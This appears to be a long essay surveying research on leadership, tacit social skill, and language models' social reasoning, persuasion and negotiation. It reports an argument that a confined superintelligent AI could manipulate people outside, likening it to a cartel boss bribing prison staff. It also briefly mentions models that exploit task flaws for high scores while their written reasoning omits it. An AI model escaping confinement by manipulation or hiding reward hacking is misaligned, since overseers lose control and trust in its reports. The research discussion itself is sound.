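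In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer used the same military tests to study 1.3 million men, of whom 26,000 had run a company. The typical head of a large company was in the top 17 per cent for cognitive ability, which corresponds to an IQ of at least 114. He was in the top 5 per cent on a combination of cognitive ability, the interview score and height. The interview score was the best single predictor of who would become a chief executive.

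These traits were far from enough to get someone the job. For each head of a large company, more than a hundred managers had a better combination of traits than the typical head but did not become one during the study's seven years. Adams and her colleagues conclude that such traits appear necessary but not sufficient. "Necessary" may be too strong, since half of the large-company heads were below the top 5 per cent.

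Data on very high earners are harder to interpret. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) studied 59,000 Swedish men and found that those with higher wages generally had higher cognitive ability. Above about €60,000 a year, though, average ability stopped rising and stayed about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation*, by the economist Marko Terviö, instead found that the relation gets steeper near the top.

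Noahpinion's *Only fools think Elon is incompetent* cites the plateau as evidence that building organisations is a talent distinct from IQ. That may be true, but the plateau is weak evidence because Keuschnigg and his colleagues measured wages, while a founder's fortune is usually in shares. The plateau could also mean the highest wages depend on luck or family connections, both of which the University of Amsterdam (2023) mentions in its announcement of the study. In any case, people who average one standard deviation above the mean are not weak outside their speciality.

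Being chosen as a leader is different from being good at leading. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton reviewed studies of performance in office in *Intellectual Brilliance and Presidential Performance* (2018). Among 342 European monarchs, rated intelligence correlated 0.67 with rated leadership. Monarchs are a useful group because most inherit the job, so they don't need charm to get it. But the raters knew whom they were rating, and may have rated some monarchs as more intelligent because they were successful.

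Researchers removed the names from biographical material on 39 American presidents before other people rated it. A trait that Simonton calls Intellectual Brilliance, which includes curiosity and wide interests as well as intelligence, correlated 0.56 with experts' ratings of the presidents' performance. None of the other 13 traits, including Machiavellianism, was associated with those ratings. The correlation is probably too high even with the names removed, because a biographer who admires a president will tend to describe him as insightful. Still, nothing in these results suggests that successful leaders have a single gift separate from their other abilities.

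### How far a skill can go

Expertium (2025) argues in *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* that some people already do things that seem like magic to the rest of us, and that an AI could presumably go further. This is a reply to people who say that intelligence is not magic when they doubt that a superintelligent AI could do anything very strange. The examples include an artist who drew New York in detail after a twenty-minute helicopter flight, the chess player Magnus Carlsen, who played ten games at once blindfolded, and Trevor Rainbolt, who can recognise a country from a photograph of its pavement.

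Two other examples concern dealing with people. The drug trafficker Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán kept control of his cartel while in prison, and Chris Voss, an FBI negotiator, persuaded two armed bank robbers by phone to surrender. Expertium thinks these cases should worry anyone who hopes to control a superintelligent AI by confining it.

Readers on LessWrong objected that most of these feats have less to do with intelligence than they seem to. Some said that Rainbolt's skill comes largely from practice and that the best-known video of him shows his luckiest guesses. Another pointed out that strong chess players already picture positions many moves ahead, so playing blindfolded adds less difficulty than it appears to. Guzmán had money and connections. His brother ran the cartel for him, and associates brought suitcases of cash to bribe the prison staff. As for Voss, a robber surrounded by police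 usually has good reason to give up.

The objection about practice barely weakens Expertium's argument. A skill acquired through practice still shows what a learner can achieve with enough examples and feedback, and an AI system might get far more practice than any person. The objection about money and connections is more serious, because it suggests that these advantages account for part of what looks like extraordinary skill. It applies most strongly to Guzmán, whose case was meant to show that a confined AI could influence people outside.

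The Voss case has a similar problem. Suppose that 80 per cent of surrounded robbers would surrender to any competent negotiator. A merely competent negotiator who handled ten of these cases would have a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, chance of succeeding every time. Among a hundred such negotiators, about eleven would have perfect records, and people would tell stories about them. Showing that a negotiator was exceptional would require comparing his results with those of others who had handled similar cases.

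Expertium's examples are good evidence that people can become astonishingly good at recognising places or playing chess, but they offer little evidence that anyone can become as good at persuasion. This is partly because social feats are harder to measure, so the lack of evidence doesn't mean that persuasion has a low ceiling.

Another reader argued that the real danger is a system with all these abilities at once. A sceptic asked why anyone should expect such a system when no known person has several of them. Expertium answered that language models already have expert or above-average knowledge in many fields, which no person has. But knowing a lot about many fields is far from being the best in the world at each, and an AI could be extraordinary in some and poor in others.

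### AI as a savant

The philosopher Susan Schneider calls this kind of uneven AI system a savant. Chilson and Schwitzgebel explain that she contrasts savants with superintelligence, which would exceed people at practically everything. She thinks chatbots are already savants. They surpass people in so many ways that a developer would have to make them worse at some things before they could pass for an ordinary person. If she is right, it would be a mistake to wait for an AI that is just like a human as a warning that superintelligence is near, because such a system may never appear.

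Chilson and Schwitzgebel largely agree, but prefer to call AI "strange intelligence". An intelligence is strange, rather than familiar, to the extent that it works and behaves differently from ours. Their main example is programs that label images. A researcher can alter a photograph so slightly that nobody sees a difference, and the program will label it as something absurd. Andrew Ilyas and his colleagues found in 2019 that the programs were responding consistently to patterns that are really in the images but that people cannot see. Critics have taken the mistakes as proof that such programs understand nothing, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare them to optical illusions, which nobody considers proof that humans lack general intelligence.

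They conclude that a single bizarre failure does not show that a system lacks wider abilities, just as a high IQ score does not show that it has them. The same caution applies to judging how an AI deals with people. A system might handle a difficult pay negotiation superbly and then tell a grieving widow that she should be glad of the extra free time. Anyone who saw only one of these conversations would misjudge it.

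"Savant" reasonably describes the unevenness of a language model's abilities, but it is misleading in other ways. A calendar savant typically has one or two outstanding skills, whereas a language model can discuss thousands of subjects. Developers can also change a system's strengths and weaknesses with each new version. Schneider's examples include Llama 2, an early chatbot whose faults later systems may not share.

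The word "savant" may also suggest that an AI's weaknesses will be social, because the savants people have heard of are often autistic, but nothing in Chilson and Schwitzgebel's account supports this. They mention everyday visual scenes and manual dexterity as hard for AI systems, so a system could in principle be superb at persuasion but unable to pack a suitcase.

Even among people, savant talent does not seem to require a loss of social ability. One theory holds that autistic savants have more time and attention for their skill because they take less interest in other people. *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism* tested this by giving questionnaires to 44 autistic adults who said they had a savant skill and 36 who did not. The savants reported more interest in systems and more worry about getting things just right, but no more difficulty with social skills or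 communication. The answers were self-reported, so the result is not conclusive, but it counts against the idea that a mind must give up one ability to excel at another.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages over AI for as long as the two are built differently. Their expectation would hold even if those advantages were only in tasks like packing suitcases. Their theory cannot predict whether people will keep an advantage in dealing with other people, and researchers can find out only by testing AI systems on this directly.

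## Whether language models can acquire tacit social skill

Some economists expected people to keep that advantage long before there were chatbots to test. David Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, started from Polanyi's remark that we can know more than we can tell, and thought that it foretold much of the history of computers at work. Applied to dealing with people, the reasoning has four steps:

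1. To automate a skill, a programmer has to write down the rules for it.
2. People with social skill cannot state the rules they follow.
3. So no programmer can write those rules down.
4. So machines will not have social skill.

A year earlier, Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013) had estimated how likely computers were to take over each of 702 occupations, and concluded that about 47 per cent of American employment was at risk. Frey and Osborne expected three bottlenecks to hold computers back: social intelligence, creativity, and the perception and handling of objects (Long Finance, *Future of Employment Presentation Slides*). A sketch from a talk by Osborne shows the chance of automation falling as jobs need more social intelligence, from dishwasher through event planner to public relations. The study predicts that automation will slow after the first wave, and that a second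 wave will follow once engineers overcome the creative and social bottlenecks (quoted in Ross Dawson, *As more jobs are automated*).

The second step is too strong, since interviewers got neonatal nurses to state cues that they could not at first explain. The first step is weaker still. Polanyi's main example of knowledge that people cannot tell was recognising a face, and phones now recognise their owners' faces although no programmer wrote down the rules for doing so. Autor described this way round the problem, writing that computer scientists were building machines that learn from human examples and so infer rules that people apply without understanding them. The philosopher John Danaher, in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), dislikes the word "paradox" for this reason. Tacit knowledge makes a task harder to automate, but a machine can have it without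 contradiction.

### What a model can absorb from text

A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next word of a text and adjusting when it predicts badly. The usual penalty for each word is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next.

Suppose that the text includes thousands of office emails, and that people who write "whatever the group decides is fine" go on to object 30 per cent of the time. Treat the outcome as a single word, "yes" or "no". A model that expects an objection only 10 per cent of the time pays an average penalty of

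0.3 × 3.32 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 1.10

and a model that expects one 30 per cent of the time pays

0.3 × 1.74 + 0.7 × 0.51 = 0.88

Training adjusts the model to reduce its penalty, so the model learns to assign a higher probability to objections after that phrase. This can happen even if nobody has stated or noticed the rule. Goldberg's formulas modelled clinicians' habits in a similar way, but with 11 weights instead of billions.

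This means the fourth step doesn't follow from the third, but it doesn't show that text contains everything a manager picks up. An email doesn't record a pause or a stiff posture. People also rarely write down what they were thinking while they were being polite. Novelists do this for their characters, but they invent the thoughts.

Human writing, and the behavior developers reward in further training, may also give a model too kind a view of human nature. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) states such a bias in its title. It tested models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 in October 2026, by having them rate people's motives and character. Most of the Claude models answered without reasoning first, so the bias might shrink if they reasoned. A model with this bias would be less likely to suspect that a friendly colleague plans to vote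 no.

### Collins on taking part

Collins classed the knowledge people gain from living in a society as collective tacit knowledge, and he doubts that language models can acquire it from text. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) grants that the models handle language startlingly well and can keep up with changing human knowledge through the internet. But he argues that learning from the internet is not socialisation, and that the models never had the upbringing through which a child first learns what matters to the people around it. He thinks this explains why they have no moral compass and present fabrications as fluently as facts.

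A child who tells a lie sees her mother's face fall, while a language model learns about such reactions only from text. This difference could matter, but fluent fabrication is poor evidence that it does. Thorndike's confidence man also fabricates fluently, even though he grew up in a family. Collins may be describing a lack of scruples, and a system could lack scruples yet have a great deal of social skill.

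Models also get some correction after they are trained on text. Developers usually have people compare a model's replies, then train it further to produce the kind those people prefer. This resembles upbringing a little, although the raters are strangers and a bad reply doesn't put a friendship at risk.

Collins's own career offers some support to the other side. He spent years among physicists who study gravitational waves. Without running an experiment, he learned to answer questions about their field well enough for other physicists to mistake him for one of them. So a person can pick up a community's judgement from its talk without doing its work. Collins could fairly reply that he learned by talking *with* the physicists, who could correct him.

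His view would be easiest to test on local or new customs. If taking part is essential, a model should do well on manners that thousands of authors have described but badly at judging what counts as lukewarm support in a particular firm. If reading is enough, giving the model a few years of the firm's messages should remove most of the difference.

### Questions about people

Researchers first gave language models the tests that psychologists use on children. *ToMBench* (2024) reports that in 2023 Michal Kosinski and a group led by Sébastien Bubeck found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did remarkably well on false-belief questions, which suggested that theory of mind might have emerged from training on text. *Can large language models reproduce humans’ perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* summarises a wider comparison of three models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 did about as well as people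 on false beliefs and at least as well on irony, hints and stories with hidden motives. It did worse only at recognising a faux pas.

In a situational judgement test, the test-taker reads about an awkward situation, often at work, and judges which response would be best or worst. Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*, gave five chatbots 12 such situations, with possible scores from −24 to 24. The 276 applicants for pilot jobs who took the same test averaged 14.2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 19.4, about 1.6 standard deviations higher, and the weakest chatbot, Gemini, averaged 13.9. In one situation, however, no chatbot ever picked the best response, while 59 per cent of the applicants did.

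In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five tests. In one question, a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before your meeting, and you must choose one of five responses. The models averaged 81 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for the people in the original studies. GPT-4 also wrote new versions of the tests, which 467 people found about as hard as the originals.

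These scores are out of date, since developers have replaced every model tested. Newer models make almost no mistakes on the classic questions. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) gave false-belief stories to Claude, GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini. Only Grok made mistakes, and only on questions about what one character thinks another believes.

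Language models did less well on a test of professional judgement. In April 2026, Ahmed, Mansoor and colleagues (*Artificial Professionalism*, 2026) gave the free versions of six chatbots, including GPT-5.3 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a practice paper for an exam that British doctors take to enter specialist training. The chatbots averaged 66 per cent. They got 80 per cent of the marks for picking the three most appropriate actions from a list, but only 57 per cent for putting four or five actions in order.

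The second figure is less bad than it looks, because an action earns a mark only if it is ranked in exactly the right place. A random order would earn one mark per question on average, or about 21 per cent of the total. Swapping two neighbouring actions loses two marks, so a chatbot that did this once in each of the 11 ranking questions, and otherwise matched the official answers, would get 31 of the 53 marks, or 58 per cent. The real exam gives partial credit for near misses, so doctors' results in it are not comparable with these.

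In *SocialArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to write a character's next line and private thoughts in a scene, rather than choose an answer. In one scene, Alex, whose company has just raised money, meets his old colleague Jamie, whose department is facing cuts. Trained annotators compared the models' answers in pairs and explained their preferences. Six of the ten most common kinds of comment were about behaviour, and these comments were mostly negative, so Wang and colleagues conclude that models are worse at acting than at understanding.

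That gap would be familiar, because Thorndike's definition also has two parts, understanding people and managing them. But the gap may instead arise because annotators find a clumsy remark easier to criticise than a mistaken inference. The ranking also included only models, so it cannot show how well a person would have done.

### What a high score leaves open

Some models may have seen the answers to the doctors' practice paper, because the paper and its marking key have been online since 2023. Mittelstädt and colleagues avoided this problem by using a test whose designers had not published the key. The chatbots still did well, so memorised answers cannot explain all of the good results.

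The models could still have relied on memorised advice, even though the answer key was unpublished. The correct answer to Schlegel and colleagues' question about the crying colleague comes from a published theory of conflict management, which was probably in the models' training data. A student who had learned that theory would also do well, but might still handle the colleague badly. The early tests of social intelligence had much the same weakness.

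The human baselines are also modest. They come from students, people recruited online and would-be pilots, none of whom we would expect to match an experienced negotiator. Mittelstädt and colleagues' study comes closest to an expert standard. In it, 109 experts had rated how effective each response would be, and Claude's ratings correlated 0.87 with theirs.

Another criticism is that a model's success may depend on familiar wording. *ToMBench* compares this possibility to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his questioner for a cue to stop tapping. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman showed that GPT-3 failed on stories it had seemed to understand when they were changed in ways a person would find trivial.

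De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories following Ullman's principles. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoebox, closes it and writes "nike shoes" on it himself. Claude, with its thinking switched off, answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes. With thinking switched on, it got full marks on five of the seven kinds of alteration.

Almost every model failed the other two. In one, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, Lin moves it to a suitcase while he is out, and Adu comes back. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. Anyone who pictures the room realises that the flower is in plain view and that Adu will see it as he walks in. De Haan and colleagues suggest that models fail because they cannot picture the scene. Whatever the cause, it is worrying that a model can fail to recognise what somebody can see when the story resembles one it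 knows well.

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most tests measure only literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what someone will do. Better wording would not make these tests measure functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to that person. A model might correctly predict that its opponent in rock-paper-scissors will always play rock, yet keep playing scissors. Riemer and colleagues found that many openly available models predicted well but struggled to adapt, even to very simple partners.

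This gap has narrowed in some newer models. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) compared answering questions about false beliefs with acting to bring beliefs about. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about an eighth as high when it had to act, so if it answered 90 per cent of the questions correctly, it would succeed at about 54 per cent of the acting tasks. GPT-5 did about equally well at both. At the acting task, people did about as well as Sonnet 4.5 and significantly worse than GPT-5.

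Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, also found that GPT-5 could adapt to different opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, with letters in place of the usual names, it adjusted to programs that looked zero, one or two steps ahead, and it beat the human average. But the people had three seconds for each move and believed they were playing against another person. With more time and a way to take notes, a person might have worked out what the program was doing. The programs also had no feelings and no history with the player, both of which can matter when dealing with people.

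### Answering at once and thinking first

An ordinary language model can answer a question about people immediately, while a reasoning model writes out steps first. This looks like the difference between a hunch and deliberation. Researchers can switch off a model's deliberation and ask it the same question again, which they cannot do with people.

Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, compared nine models from 2024 and 2025 on three sets of questions. HiToM has stories about people moving objects, with questions as nested as where Ann thinks Bob thinks Cara thinks Dan thinks the pumpkin is. ToMATO's questions are about the thoughts of people in a conversation, and ToMBench's cover a broad range of mental states. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the pairs.

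| | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V3 (no reasoning)** | 69 | 78 | 76 |
| **DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning)** | 55 | 75 | 80 |
| **Qwen3-8B, reasoning off** | 56 | 71 | 67 |
| **Qwen3-8B, reasoning on** | 48 | 65 | 73 |
| **Qwen3-32B, reasoning off** | 59 | 73 | 75 |
| **Qwen3-32B, reasoning on** | 68 | 71 | 78 |

Reasoning helped models on ToMBench, hurt them slightly on ToMATO and had mixed effects on HiToM. More reasoning could also lower accuracy. OpenAI's o3 answered 84 per cent of the HiToM questions correctly at its lowest effort setting and 69 per cent at its highest. Gong and colleagues conclude that long deliberation harms social reasoning, because there are no intermediate results to check and a model can abandon a correct first idea.

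A length limit may explain part of this. When possible, Gong and colleagues limited each answer to 2,048 tokens, the word fragments that models produce. At about four characters per token, that is roughly 8,200 characters, and DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM clustered between 8,000 and 10,000. If the limit included the reasoning, some of these answers may be wrong only because the model reached the limit before finishing.

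That would also explain why Qwen3-8B's score on HiToM rose from 48 to 71 per cent when Gong and colleagues stopped it after 1,500 tokens of reasoning and made it answer. The limit is less likely to explain the losses on ToMATO, where the reasoning was usually shorter.

Thinking mostly helped in the stories that de Haan and colleagues used. On a test about who knows what about whom, Claude answered every question correctly with thinking and 92 per cent without it. They attribute this more to reliability than to any new ability, because the model could already solve such problems but was less likely to make mistakes with thinking.

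In one of their stories, however, Claude did worse with thinking. A boy cleaning the kitchen spills a bag of flour, and his father says, "Wow, everything is so clean now!" Claude recognised the sarcasm when it answered without thinking. When it thought first, it considered sarcasm but decided that the father had probably not noticed the mess. This is only one story, but people can make a similar mistake when they over-analyse a text message.

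Step-by-step reasoning can reduce models' performance on tasks "where thinking makes humans worse", according to the title of *Mind your step (by step)*, a paper cited in *CogGym* (2026). The human evidence was mixed too. Describing a face in words made it harder to recognise, but careful reasoning seemed to help the Harvard professionals. The effect of thinking seems to vary with the task in both people and models, so neither set of results supports a general rule that social judgement works best when it is instinctive.

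Sohail and colleagues found that a single deliberate step can help. In a game between an employee who may shirk and an employer who may inspect, they had some models predict the employer's next move before choosing their own. GPT-4.1's average payoff per round rose from 18.5 to 27.8, about as high as the human players'. DeepSeek's rose from 18.0 to 25.1 and Gemini's from 14.2 to 22.4, even though DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse, so the benefit may not depend on accurate prediction.

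The last two models can hardly have gained from knowing what their opponent was thinking. Across the groups, players who changed their move more often earned more. Making a prediction may have helped mainly by breaking habits that the opponent could exploit.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A model that writes out its reasoning has a deliberate skill only if the writing describes what actually produced the answer.

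There is little reason to trust a model's explanation when it answers first and explains later. Claude first said that Jake expected shoes, explaining that the label would override his memory of packing the toys. When De Haan and colleagues asked why, Claude changed its answer to toys, because Jake had just put them there himself. Both explanations were fluent, but at most one can describe how Claude reached a settled view. People defending a hunch can similarly give fluent explanations that don't describe how they reached it.

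Reasoning written before the answer is better evidence, because it can affect the answer. Qwen3-32B got 58 of the deepest HiToM questions right both with and without reasoning, 49 only with it, and 39 only without it. The written steps evidently corrected many answers and made many others wrong. But a step can influence an answer without being the whole reason for it. Gong and colleagues describe models that went through the list of possible answers looking for a justification for each. Removing the list raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 55 to 69 per cent.

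De Haan and colleagues also cite research on models that exploit flaws in a task to get a high score. When a model could do this without writing out any steps, its written reasoning rarely mentioned the exploit. The same research found that models sometimes write down their true reasoning.

A similar check would work for social judgement. A researcher could ask a model how a colleague will vote, then ask again after adding that the chief executive expects him to vote yes. If the answer changes but the written reasoning mentions only the colleague's budget, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer. The model's judgement would be tacit in that respect, even if it had written out many steps.

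### Beliefs inside the model

Researchers can study a language model's internal processing as well as what it writes. The model turns text into long lists of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. A researcher can give it many stories in which a character is either right or wrong about something, record the numbers, and fit a weighted formula that uses them to tell the two kinds of story apart. If the formula also works on new stories, the numbers contain information about whether the character is mistaken.

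The model might not use that information. To test this, the researcher changes the numbers while the model is reading, in the direction that the formula associates with a mistaken character, and checks whether the model's answer changes. Even if it does, the information may not affect the model's actions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models do not always act in line with the predictions they state. This fits Riemer and colleagues' distinction, since a model could register that someone is mistaken and then act as if it hadn't.

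It is easy to infer too much from these experiments. Stories about characters with mistaken beliefs tend to contain phrases such as "while she was out", and a formula might detect the phrase rather than the mistaken belief. Researchers can guard against this by adding stories in which the character goes out but nothing is moved, or in which she watches through a window.

If a representation survives such checks and the model cannot report it, the model has something very like the manager's sense that something was off. However, an outsider can read the model's representation, which nobody can yet do with the manager's sense.

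### Whether training carries over

There is little evidence on whether training a model for one social task, such as handling customer complaints, makes it better at another, such as handling a divided committee. Gong and colleagues cite an experiment that rewarded small models for correct answers to questions about beliefs. The models could end up with worthless reasoning and do worse than models that had learned from worked examples. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) draws the broader lesson from the same work that models may be able to pass current tests without simulating anyone's mental states. If so, a model that trains on one test and improves on another may only have learned a shortcut that works on both.

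Training in mathematics and coding does not seem to reliably improve social skill. Wang and colleagues point to models that match each other on technical tests but differ substantially in SocialArena, and they describe social intelligence as "largely orthogonal" to problem-solving. That description is too strong, because the smallest models in their ranking also came last. If the two abilities were unrelated, small models should have been spread throughout the ranking. A modest positive relation, as in people, would fit the results better.

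Wang and colleagues also found that the ranking changed from one kind of social situation to another, and took this as a sign that models generalise poorly. Chance could account for some of the change. The annotators cast 17,676 votes, at least three per contest, so each model took part in fewer than 800 contests, or about 130 for each of the six kinds of situation. With so few, a model's winning percentage would typically be off by four or five points, and models in the middle of the table could easily change places.

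A more direct test would be to train one of two copies of a model on office disputes, then ask both to predict how members of hospital committees voted. The votes would have to be recent enough that neither copy could have read about them. Votes would also be a better answer key than most of these tests have, because they do not depend on an expert's opinion of what a person should have felt.

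## AI agents dealing with people and with each other

An AI system that can predict how people will vote may still be unable to persuade them to vote differently. The best evidence on how well AI systems deal with people concerns persuasion, because researchers can measure a person's opinion before and after a conversation. How well these systems bargain and form alliances with people is harder to judge, because most recent experiments have set AI agents against each other.

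### Persuading a stranger

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with people of increasing skill. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with a British policy proposal, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, then rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, so the researchers could subtract any change that would have happened anyway. The table gives the results in points on the scale.

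| Persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| **Members of the public (132)** | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| **Best performers in a persuasion tournament (87)** | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| **Elite debaters (56)** | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| **Professional canvassers (19)** | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The models, which came from several companies, shifted opinion by about 13 points. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The typical canvasser had held around 10,000 such conversations at work. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of each human persuader in the first two experiments separately, and found nobody who reliably beat the AI's average. Of the participants who opposed a proposal at the start, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking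 to a person, depending on the group that person belonged to.

In a further experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years increased the average donation by about 7 pence over the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21 pence. These sums are small, and someone who gives away part of a bonus may still refuse to set up a monthly payment.

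The contest suited the AI systems in some respects. Canvassers, who talk for a living, had to type. To keep out AI-written text, the researchers prevented people from pasting in prepared answers or typing while they waited for a reply. Everyone was also dealing with a stranger, so no persuader could draw on existing trust.

Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. This fading would matter more to a manager who needs an ally next year than to one who needs a vote within days.

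### Information or insight

An AI might win these contests because it reads its listener better or because it gives the listener more information. Two of the experiments help distinguish between these explanations.

In one experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's view, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims. Their deficit relative to the AI in the same experiment shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1, but the improvement in their own persuasiveness was small enough to be chance.

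In the other, the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and reply speed. The debaters had averaged 54 words a message and taken about 95 seconds to reply, while the AI had averaged 294 words and replied within a second. Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of factual claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of people and models, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was getting things wrong.

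So the AI's advantage seems to come mainly from volume. This could be because a persuader who doesn't know what matters to a listener is more likely to hit on it by making more arguments. Suppose that only one of fifty possible arguments would move a particular person. Someone who makes 5 of them at random has a 10 per cent chance of including the right one, and someone who makes 37 has a 74 per cent chance. The manager brought up late deliveries over a single coffee because she had some idea of what was troubling her colleague. An AI that knew nothing about him might have made many other points first.

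The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, however. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to the debaters' conversations, a 54 per cent increase, which implies that they went from about 3 claims to between 4 and 5. They then did as well as the slowed-down AI, which made 12. The debaters' claims were therefore more effective on average, perhaps because they chose arguments to suit the person or worded them better. Skill in reading people may have helped, but the experiments did not isolate it. People who said they had relied on stories, values or listening did no better than those who had relied on facts, but this comparison is weak because they chose their own approach. The AI was following instructions to supply information, the strategy that earlier research had found most effective for changing attitudes.

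### What warmth and dominance win

Talking a great deal can be enough to persuade someone, but a negotiator has to get something back and may lose the deal by asking for too much. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. In the final round, 197 agents each bargained with all the others over a rental contract, a job contract and the price of a chair. The preliminary and final rounds together included 180,098 negotiations.

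Another model scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and sympathy for the other side's needs) and for dominance (firmness and pressing one's own needs). An agent could score high on both. Warm agents reached more deals and earned more overall, but they earned less per deal than colder agents. Dominant agents got better terms but more often failed to reach a deal.

The scoring shows how warmth can still come out ahead. In the contract negotiations, an agent that failed to reach a deal received 500 points. Suppose that a warm agent closes 90 per cent of its deals and gets 1,800 points from each, while a dominant one closes 70 per cent and gets 2,000:

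0.9 × 1,800 + 0.1 × 500 = 1,670

0.7 × 2,000 + 0.3 × 500 = 1,550

If the other side had no alternatives, and so accepted the dominant agent's terms 90 per cent of the time as well, the dominant agent would average 1,850 and win. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, also thinks warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives.

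MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two of the entries. An agent called "The Art of the Deal" was told to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness, and its opponents kept walking away. "Therapist 2.0" was told to put building rapport first, then use what it learned from listening to get as much value as possible. It did well on nearly everything, which suggests that warmth worked best as a way to keep the other side talking.

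Many of the people who wrote the instructions had guessed otherwise. After seeing their results from the preliminary round, they made their agents colder and more dominant on average. That round involved only haggling over a price, where one side's gain is the other's loss and dominance does help, so they may have drawn the wrong lesson for the contracts that followed.

The competition did not assign warmth at random, and people who asked for it may also have written better instructions in other ways. The larger limitation is that every agent, including every opponent, ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The agents also supplied the ratings of how satisfied the other side felt, though in a separate check these correlated 0.58 with people's ratings. The competition is good evidence of how such agents treat each other, but it doesn't show how a current model would do against an experienced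 human negotiator.

Some of the most successful tactics would make little sense between people. One agent tricked its opponents into disclosing what they would accept, which a person would probably have seen through. It claimed more value than any other agent but ranked in the bottom 4 per cent for the impression it left. The overall winner used a more familiar tactic. Before each negotiation, it wrote out its goals, its priorities and the point at which it would walk away. Rackham and Carlisle's skilled negotiators also prepared, by considering more possible outcomes than average negotiators did, but a person could hardly prepare for nearly 400 negotiations in a row, as the agent did.

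Agents have also traded real goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents bought and sold employees' belongings in a company chat channel without asking the owners to approve sales. The company ran four versions of the market at once and honoured the trades in one of them. Agents can evidently complete such deals unaided, but that is an undemanding test, and even a good result is little evidence of how someone reached it. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, found that people and AI systems can perform equally well in group bargaining while using quite different approaches.

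### Cicero, a planner that talks

The board game Diplomacy is closer to committee politics than to bargaining over a chair, which involves two parties and ends with a yes or a no. Seven players, each controlling a European power, compete for territories called supply centres. Before every turn they negotiate in private, and none of their promises are binding. They then all reveal their moves at once. Players need allies because the powers start out fairly evenly matched, but allies have reason to betray each other because only one player can win outright.

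Meta's Cicero was the first AI system to play the full game at a human level. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, explain how it combined a planner with a language model:

- From the board and the messages so far, it predicted what each of the other players was likely to do.
- The planner chose Cicero's own best move in light of those predictions.
- For the player it was about to write to, the planner considered only moves that the player might plausibly make, and picked whichever helped Cicero most. An ally's surrender would help enormously, but no ally would agree to it.
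- The language model, which had trained on messages from 40,408 human games, wrote a message to fit the two planned moves.
- Filters threw out messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or gave too much away.

Cicero repeated this every time it sent or received a message. In 2022 it played 40 games in an online league whose members did not know it was a program. It scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10 per cent of those who had played more than once.

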